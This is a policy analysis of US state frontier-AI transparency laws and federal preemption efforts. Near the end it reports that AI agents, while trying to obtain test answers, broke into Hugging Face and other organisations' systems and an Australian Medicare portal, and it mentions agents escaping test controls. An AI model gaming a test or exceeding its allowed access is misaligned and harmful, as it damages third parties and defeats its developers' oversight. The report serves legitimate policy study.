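Government offices sometimes fail to protect sensitive data. In 2015 the federal Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2022 California's Department of Justice accidentally exposed personal details of about 192,000 applicants for concealed-carry gun permits. Neither office had an obvious reason to be careless, so a statutory promise of confidentiality offers little reassurance.

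Little is public about how the two AI offices guard their files. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and the public to a "secure TFAIA Portal", which appears under the name of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Putting a cybersecurity unit in charge is sensible, but the page gives no information about how the office stores the reports, how many people can open them or whether outsiders have tested the system. Cal OES has good reason not to publish its defences in full, though it could report that they had been independently tested.

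New York also has a portal, and according to National Law Review, large developers must set up access and confirm that the people using it may act for the company. That check helps stop impostors from filing but doesn't protect the files once they arrive. The Department of Financial Services, where DIGIT sits, already enforces cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers and handles confidential information about them. WRFA reported that department staff with cybersecurity expertise were working on the new system with the state's information technology office and homeland security division.

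DIGIT is very new. Governor Hochul named its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Finance.ua reported that Gilman had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a security and compliance company, and that the state hadn't yet said how large the office would be. An office that is still hiring while it sets up its systems is more likely to make mistakes. The first quarterly summaries under the standard schedule aren't due until the end of April 2027, so the office has some extra time.

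More institutions may soon handle the material. New York has founded a research centre at Binghamton University that will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, The Paypers reported. This adds no risk if the researchers see only published frameworks, but if DIGIT also shares internal-use summaries, the university will need protections as good as DIGIT's. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. A shared platform would probably be safer than several improvised channels, but it would also give more people access to the reports.

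The states should address most of these risks by changing how they store reports. New York could adopt California's need-to-know rule and require DIGIT to weigh security before it shares anything. Both states could let officials read the most sensitive passages at the developer's premises instead of keeping copies, much as Illinois lets developers do with their auditors. Repeal would eliminate the danger but leave the state without the reports. It makes sense only if the offices can't protect even a short summary, or if the summaries are almost useless to them.

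### When there is too little to read

The protections against leaks make it easy for a company to publish very little. CalMatters (2025) observed that SB 53's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility", because part of what developers disclose goes only to Cal OES. Even in the published part, a company could withhold an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret. Readers who suspected this couldn't sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act to see the unredacted version, because only the attorney general can seek penalties.

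A company that describes a particular test in its framework and blacks out the details has to explain why. It can avoid this by writing vaguely, for example that it uses "appropriate evaluations", which leaves nothing to redact. New York's requirement for detail may limit this tactic, depending on how strictly DIGIT interprets it.

The states could require more disclosure without helping Chinese rivals. A company can publish what a test measured, how the model scored, what score would have stopped the release, and whether outsiders checked the result, while keeping the test questions and the training method secret. A Chinese engineer would gain almost nothing from this information, but it is most of what a reader needs to judge whether the company took the risk seriously.

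## Is the real burden the number of state laws, and would a federal standard remove it?

Many critics accept that AI developers should disclose how they manage risk, but don't want fifty states each writing their own version of the requirement. Thierer and Lehane both made similar arguments. So far three states have passed such laws for frontier developers, and the laws share most of their text.

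### Where one document is enough

A company facing overlapping rules can usually follow the strictest one everywhere. This fails only if one state forbids what another requires, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois don't appear to conflict in that way.

| Duty | Will one document do? | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Yes, if it has the detail New York requires | Little |
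| Transparency report | Yes | Little |
| Internal-use risk summary | Yes, sent to three offices | New York must agree to any schedule that isn't quarterly |
| Incident report | Yes, filed three times | The deadline, and what starts the clock |
| Registration | No | Separate forms, renewal dates and payments in New York and Illinois |
| Audit | Only Illinois requires one | The whole duty |
| Whistleblower protection | One internal channel can probably serve everywhere | New York's law has no such section |

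Apart from the audit, the differences are mostly about deadlines and forms. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Differences of interpretation could cause more trouble, because three offices may disagree about questions such as when a change to a framework is "material". DIGIT can also add reporting requirements by rule.

New York chose to make its law similar to California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor first proposed replacing the RAISE Act with the exact wording of California's law. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the three laws together as a "de facto national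 standard" for safety and incident reporting.

More states would add little work if they copied the same text. If all fifty did, a large developer would send 200 internal-use summaries a year instead of 12. At two hours each, those would take 400 hours, about a fifth of one employee's year. Fifty laws with nothing in common, at 2,810 hours each (the top of Rinehart's range), would occupy about 68 full-time employees. A developer with 1,000 research and engineering staff would slow down by almost 7% and lose about seven weeks of lead over two years. The patchwork argument is therefore strong against fifty different laws, but fairly weak against three similar ones.

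### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal budget about $600 billion better off by 2035, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, because Wagener expects businesses to adopt AI faster without state laws, become more productive and pay more tax. The size of each effect depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Federal revenue is roughly 17% of national output, so the tax figure implies about $3.3 trillion of additional output.

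Very little of this could come from repealing frontier transparency laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and SB 53 was the only one of the three frontier laws signed when it published the estimate. A hospital that buys an AI system has no duties under SB 53, so the law could slow the hospital's adoption only by delaying new models or making them more expensive. Even if ten developers each spent a pessimistic $10 million a year on compliance, the total over ten years would be only $1 billion.

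The estimate might still be useful in an argument about state rules for businesses that use AI. But it measures savings to the federal budget and doesn't show how many months of its lead over China the US would keep because of preemption.

### Do light laws lead to heavier ones?

As predicted, Illinois has already gone further by requiring an annual audit. California legislators have considered SB 813, which originally would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and AB 1405, which proposed a state register of AI auditors. Governor Hochul has shown interest in ways to shut down dangerous models.

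The best evidence for the prediction is a New York bill called the RAISE Act 2.0, introduced at the end of October 2026, two months before the first RAISE Act takes effect. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, even if they have not released a product. They would have to report every quarter how much of their AI research is automated, and report significant increases in risk within 72 hours. State-licensed examiners would check their safety practices and risk assessments.

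The bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. These powers could shorten the US lead much more than a duty to publish. If limits on computing power slowed American research by 5% for two years, the lead would shrink by 37 days. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored both RAISE bills, said it was time to "rein in the AI arms race", so he evidently considers some slowing desirable.

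The usual reply is that each step needs its own vote and its own reasons. New York's legislature could reject the new bill, and Hochul could veto it or weaken it, as she did with the first one. The light laws also probably did not cause the heavier proposals. SB 1047 came before SB 53, and New York's original ban on risky releases came before its transparency law, so legislators had already thought of stricter rules before they passed disclosure laws. The sponsors of RAISE 2.0 point to recent incidents involving AI systems. Its supporters cite one such incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have happened even without SB 53.

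But an existing law does make the next one easier to pass. DIGIT already has a director and a portal, and it will soon have a register of companies. A legislature that would hesitate to create an agency to regulate computing might be willing to give that authority to an existing office. Critics are therefore right to expect more proposals, which gives them good reason to fight limits on computing power when a legislature considers them. But repealing SB 53 would not remove the incidents or most of the political pressure they create.

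### What Washington has tried

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reports that Trump justified the order by citing the race with China, saying at the signing that there would be only one winner. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026.

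The order didn't change any developer's obligations. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating a task force doesn't by itself displace state law. Congress can override state laws when it acts within its powers, but the Justice Department has to persuade a court that a particular state law is invalid.

Political pressure may have worked better. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote Utah's HB 286, which used the same computing and revenue thresholds and 15-day deadline as SB 53 but also required child-protection plans for some chatbots. On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia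 then beat a sitting senator in his party's primary with 69.5% of the vote, so Republican voters in his district didn't punish him for the bill.

On 20 March the White House released a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework has no legal force of its own. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

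None of these steps has displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and there is no known lawsuit against either. The Justice Department instead joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). Colorado replaced that law in May, before any court had ruled on the challenge.

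Another case brought by xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could matter more. The company is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that this requirement violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that much depends on how strict a test the appeal court applies. Few disclosure laws would be safe under strict scrutiny. The lower court applied an intermediate test and refused to block the law, while California wants a more lenient test.

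*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed doubtful of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November. The judges had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal courts in California and other western states, but not those in New York or Illinois.

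### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the first detailed proposal in Congress to replace the state frontier laws. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill itself did not distinguish federalizing those laws from preempting them. Two software and technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO and several consumer groups objected to the preemption clause (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). A letter from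 203 state lawmakers also opposed the three-year block.

The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They introduced the safety part on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Section 9(b) would bar states from moving to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*).

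The bill doesn't define "new". A court could read the word as exempting duties that states had already imposed, which would save SB 53. But the ban on enforcing laws, as well as adopting them, suggests that existing laws are covered. The sponsors clearly intended to cover them, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets.

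The timing could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objects that preemption would start immediately, while the federal system of outside assessment would take years to build. The bill's text partly supports this objection: section 9 has no delayed start, but developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal framework and arrange their first audit. During that year, if courts read section 9 as its sponsors do, no state could enforce its own framework requirement. Unlike the June draft, the bill has no expiry date for preemption.

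On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the clause to floor preemption, which would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. She has published only a summary of the new version.

### What a federal law would change

A federal ceiling, which section 9(b) seems to create, would end most variation between states and block much of RAISE 2.0. But only three similar laws are in place, so there is little variation to remove. On Rinehart's highest figure, merging them into one would save a developer with 1,000 research and engineering staff at most two days of lead over two years. Developers would still face more than one enforcer, because the bill lets state attorneys general opt in to enforce it.

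The FRONTIER Act would also add its own duties. Every large developer would need an annual audit, and those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need continuous assessment by a federally licensed organisation.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals if the danger continues. A provisional order followed by a final one could stop work on a model for about four and a half months, which is at least half of the six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks described. Such orders should be rare, and a company could move staff to other models. Still, this power is closer to what Sacks feared than anything in SB 53. People who want a federal standard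 to reduce delay therefore have reason to consider the whole bill, not only section 9.

A national law still wouldn't bind a lab that trains its models in China and sells them only there. The federal government would have somewhat more power than the states over Chinese companies that do business in America. An emergency order binds anyone who knowingly acts with the developer, so it might stop an American cloud company from offering a Chinese model on the developer's behalf. It probably couldn't stop a company that downloaded the weights and ran them independently.

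The bill would still not cover most of the Chinese models with published training figures, because it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if more efficient training produced equally dangerous models below it. The burden on American and Chinese developers would be no more equal than it is now.

The bill would help the US lead in one way that the state laws don't, by counting the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. If Chinese spies copied a leading American model, the developer would have to tell the Commerce Department, which could warn other companies.

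A federal floor would do less for critics of the patchwork. It would give every state the same minimum, but New York could still limit computing power if RAISE 2.0 passed. Somebody would also have to decide which laws are "more protective". If the federal bill kept its annual audit, New York's law could have a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but no audit. A court could compare the two laws as wholes or one duty at a time, and that choice would determine whether the RAISE Act stayed in force. For supporters of the state laws, though, a floor would reduce the danger that Congress replaces them with something weaker.

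### The companies, the accord and the new Congress

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Such rules would bind OpenAI's American rivals equally and could spare the company from differing state rules. They would do little to address Lehane's 2025 complaint that Chinese companies are unlikely to obey American laws.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and it does not change state laws. It weakens the case against Illinois's audit requirement, because several of the companies that would have to pay for an audit have now agreed to some form of outside audit.

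The November elections made a ceiling less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act will lapse with the old Congress in January unless it passes first, and Trahan may go ahead with her new version without Obernolte. That version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in the roundup.

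But Democrats can't pass a federal floor alone. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. If he signed, he would be accepting the stricter state laws his executive order was meant to fight.

States may therefore act first. Democrats won full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships. If the new majorities copy SB 53, American developers will have to send more forms but write almost nothing new. Copying the computing limits in RAISE 2.0 could instead shorten developers' lead over China by weeks.

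## Do the laws let the public hold developers to their word?

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report on each new model, and they may not make materially false statements about the risks. Journalists, researchers or employees can compare what a company did with what it wrote and tell the attorney general if the two don't match. Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. Each further state that copied SB 53 would add another attorney general who could sue developers for breaking promises already in their frameworks.

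The comparison works only if the company has promised something definite and somebody can see whether it kept the promise.

| What a company might promise | Evidence of a breach | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| To publish the results of its cyberattack tests before each release | A missing or late result | Anyone |
| To withhold a model with dangerous cyber abilities until certain safeguards are running | The model's risk rating, and records of the safeguards | Outsiders may see the rating; employees know about the safeguards |
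| To stop using a model internally if it evades monitoring | Internal logs | Employees, or the state with a subpoena |
| To take "appropriate" measures against serious risks | Almost nothing would count | Nobody |

Suppose a breach leads to a penalty only if the framework clearly rules out the conduct, somebody notices, the attorney general sues and the state wins. If each step had an 80% chance, the state would penalise about 41% of breaches. If vague wording cut the first chance to 10%, the share would fall to about 5%, even if watchdogs were just as alert and the attorney general just as willing to sue.

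### What developers have published

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53's full duties apply to five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These five companies had each published some kind of safety policy before the law took effect. Anthropic then wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53.

The Brookings article also claims that no existing model had reached the law's computing threshold, which would mean the law applied to no one, but the companies haven't acted as if that were true. Still, outsiders often can't check whether a particular model is covered, because leading American developers rarely publish how much computing they used.

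In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks. They scored each framework against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already found in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Most companies didn't state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or say which capabilities would make them pause development.

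Choosing and weighting 65 criteria takes judgement, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company controls 35% of its risks. But an outsider would need the missing items to show that a company had broken a promise. A low-scoring framework can also be legal, because companies decide what to promise. Repeating the assessment on the frameworks now in force would show whether the threat of a lawsuit has made companies more precise or more cautious.

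### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out risk levels and the safeguards for each. Within a week the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for any model at that level, to stop it from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

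OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't rule autonomy out, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

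A court would have to decide what the framework meant before deciding whether OpenAI had followed it. SB 53 doesn't specify whose reading should prevail when the wording is unclear. In contract cases, judges often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. Doing the same with safety frameworks would give companies a reason to write clearly, while accepting any plausible reading the company offered would give them a reason to keep their promises vague.

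OpenAI could be liable even if it honestly misread its own promise. The law excuses a false statement about compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but the separate duty to follow the framework has no such exception.

OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release and publishing the change and the reasons for it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

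The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The complaint made OpenAI explain publicly how it interpreted its own rule and how little it could measure. Until a court rules on such a case, other developers won't know whether ambiguous wording protects them.

### Anthropic's weaker pledge to pause

Later that month Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy first published in 2023. The old version committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The new version took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company also introduced public plans for its safety work, along with periodic risk reports.

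SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to justify the change. The duty to publish and explain a material change applies to a company's frontier AI framework, and Anthropic had written a separate document for that purpose. If the rewrite also materially changed the framework, Anthropic had 30 days, until 26 March, to publish the new text and its reasons. Otherwise, the law let Anthropic change its voluntary policy without giving reasons, though it published the new policy anyway.

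A company with two documents can put modest commitments in the legally binding one and more ambitious ones in the other. The ban on false statements still applies to the voluntary document, because it covers a company's public statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever they appear. Anthropic couldn't legally have abandoned its pledge in secret while continuing to advertise it. But it could abandon the pledge openly, and SB 53 would have allowed that even if the pledge had been in the legally binding document.

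When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it expected a common rule to remove the temptation to cut corners on safety. Less than six months later, it made its own pledge depend partly on its lead over rivals. A disclosure duty can stop a company from secretly cutting back on safety, but any company can still lower its promises if it discloses the change. Removing the temptation would require a shared minimum standard. Anthropic could fairly reply that a pause by one company achieves little if its competitors carry on, and that a weaker promise it intends to keep is more honest than a stronger one it expects to break.

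### Employees who report a broken promise

Many promises concern things that only employees can see, so whistleblower rules matter to enforcement. SB 53's own protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. If the company retaliates against these employees for a protected report, they can sue, ask the court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and recover legal fees if they win.

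A tester who discovers that a company released a model without a promised safeguard can safely tell the attorney general or use the company's anonymous channel, but the law does not protect a tester who goes to a newspaper or the Midas Project. Outsiders who check a company's conduct against its written commitments therefore can't count on protected insiders for evidence.

SB 53's special protection doesn't cover a salesperson or an ordinary programmer, but California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to a superior with power to investigate. Before 2026, breaking a voluntary safety policy usually wasn't a violation of law, so an employee who reported it might not have been protected. SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to depart from its own framework, so the older statute now covers those reports.

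Accounts disagree about whether SB 53 protects contractors. *California's SB 53*, a summary from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, includes them among the people protected. But a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended in November 2026 that California extend the protections to contractors and former employees, which implies they aren't already covered, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel's reading fits the statute better, since the statute's special protection applies to "covered employees". Whether contractors are covered matters because developers often hire outside specialists to look for dangerous behaviour in their models.

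New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects workers who tell a supervisor or public body about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 2022 the labour law has also covered former employees and independent contractors, so a contract tester may be better protected in New York than in California. But New York doesn't require an anonymous reporting channel or regular briefings for directors. Illinois's Act has its own whistleblower section, and Tam, in *United States*, describes a narrower Connecticut law focused on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

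Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report, with names removed, on the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. That should make it clearer how much employees use the state's rules.

### The state's case against OpenAI

The most prominent enforcement action of SB 53's first year seems to be based on older laws. After the Hugging Face break-in, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, and he subpoenaed the company at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). That week he said his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

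On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he claimed that OpenAI had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleged that the company had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found.

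This case is partly about a company's promises, though its legal basis lies elsewhere, which raises doubts about what SB 53 adds. Federal law may also cover broken promises. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break the commitments they made publicly at the White House in September.

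SB 53 would make some of these cases easier. To prove deception, the federal commission normally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. Someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails may never have thought about its developer's threshold for bioweapon risk. Under SB 53, the state doesn't have to show that any customer relied on the promise. A large developer also can't avoid liability by making no promises, because it has to publish a framework. If OpenAI's framework had promised a particular kind of monitoring during tests, California could have sued the company for not doing it, without proving that the break-in was a nuisance.

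### Weak standards, little checking and small fines

The most basic criticism is that developers write the standards the state judges them by. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. ARI preferred New York's original bill, which would have banned unreasonably risky releases.

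In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A specific test required in 2025 might have given regulators little information about the agents of 2026. A company can revise its published promises as the technology changes, and the law requires it to follow each version while that version is in effect.

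*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, adds that legislators can lock in bad rules by acting too early or leave people exposed by waiting. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. That is a good reason to start with disclosure, but it gets weaker each year if the disclosures don't produce the evidence. The report says that SB 53 shouldn't be the last step and that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Its contributors know the subject well, but some have since taken jobs with interested parties. One now works at Anthropic and another at Cal OES, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

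Critics also object that nobody in California routinely checks whether developers follow their frameworks. The OpenAI subpoena shows that the state can demand information once it suspects a breach, but it may never suspect a company that hides one well. Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, should help. In California, Newsom has signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on outside assessors and auditors, and ordered state agencies to speed up work on both, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

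Newsom's panel proposed going much further, with the state setting minimum standards and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, which would help with a conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them.

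Stronger checking would strengthen the China-competition objection. If an auditor had to complete a two-week test before each release, the test could delay every release by up to 14 days. That would reduce the US lead far more than SB 53's paperwork would. Auditors could avoid most of the delay by testing during development or by checking records after release, though a check after release can't stop a dangerous model from reaching the public.

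The fines are small for the companies that matter most. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, in about 13 minutes. If releasing a model a week early raised that week's revenue by 1%, the company would gain about $7.7 million, so a single fine wouldn't make the breach unprofitable even if the state were certain to win. According to FPF, SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the model's computing. For a model that used $500 million of computing, the maximum would have been $50 million.

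Courts could narrow this difference by counting one breach as several violations. If they counted each day of a month-long breach separately, the maximum penalty would be about $30 million, though SB 53 doesn't specify daily counting. A lawsuit can also hurt a company beyond the fine, because the state can demand internal emails and question executives under oath. For a company that sells to banks and governments, those disclosures could do more damage than the penalty.

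### Evidence from other industries

Other industries provide better evidence on whether compulsory disclosure changes conduct. A 2010 federal law required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public elsewhere. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these owners' mines with mines not subject to the requirement, and found in 2017 that it reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%, but also reduced labour productivity by about 0.9%. If disclosure slowed American AI research by the same percentage, the US lead would shrink by about a week over two years, though mining is a poor guide to the size of the effect on AI.

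The estimated effect was larger for drinking water. In a 2008 paper, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts water utilities after federal law required utilities to give customers yearly water quality reports. They found that larger utilities, which had to mail the reports to customers, cut total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

The evidence from restaurants is less encouraging. In 2003 Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the effect in 2019 with better data, and it disappeared. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness later fell even in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

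The mines and water utilities had to disclose events that people could count and compare, such as injuries and violations of a fixed limit, and a mine owner couldn't choose its own definition of an injury. Under SB 53, developers choose their own tests and risk levels, so a reader can't easily tell whether OpenAI's "high" is more dangerous than another company's top rating. Transparency may therefore bring smaller benefits than it did in mining and water supply unless states ask for facts that can be compared across companies. These could include how many days outside testers had with a model before release, which safeguards they defeated, and how often the company departed from its framework. DIGIT could ask for such facts under its existing power to add reporting and publication requirements.

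## Do the reports warn governments of dangerous domestic systems in time?

Published frameworks mostly help outsiders judge a company's conduct afterwards. State officials depend for warnings on two confidential documents from developers, the incident report and the internal-use risk summary. During SB 53's first year, AI agents built by American companies broke into several other organisations' systems. On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, told legislators that news of these incidents had come from voluntary disclosure, not from any reporting duty (hearing transcript, CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

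### What each document can tell a state

An incident report briefly describes something that has already happened, while an internal-use summary can describe something that hasn't, because it covers the company's assessment of what its models might do while its own staff are running them.

Summaries matter because developers usually use their best models before anyone else does. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the models companies run internally will usually be more capable than the public ones and may have fewer safeguards. They think the gap could grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. A transparency report is due only when a company makes a model available to outsiders. Until then, the summary is the only regular filing from which a state is likely to learn what the model can do.

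Quarterly summaries are too slow to warn governments in time. If a danger appears at a random point in a quarter, the quarter ends about 45 days later on average. New York then allows up to 30 days for filing, so DIGIT could wait about 75 days on average, and four months at worst, to learn of the danger.

But a summary could be useful as a forecast. OpenAI told the August hearing that the attack on Hugging Face involved an unusually persistent internal model and hacking tests run with reduced safeguards. If a summary had described the plans for those tests in advance, officials could have asked how OpenAI intended to contain the model.

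But a company might not have to mention such plans. SB 53 doesn't define internal use, so a developer could argue that testing a model isn't the same as using it. The duty also applies only to assessments the company has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule gives companies a reason to assess less, or less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for assessments.

### Three events in 2026

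Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions by OpenAI's agents between 9 and 13 July, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test OpenAI had set them. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its agents' role on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

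OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check about 141,000 logs of its own tests. It found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that an outside evaluator had left a test environment connected to the internet, although the model had been told it had no connection. The organisations had names very similar to those used in the test. Guru said that no customer data was affected and that Anthropic had notified the organisations. The earliest incident was in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

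In the third event, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, and Australia heard about it on 10 September.

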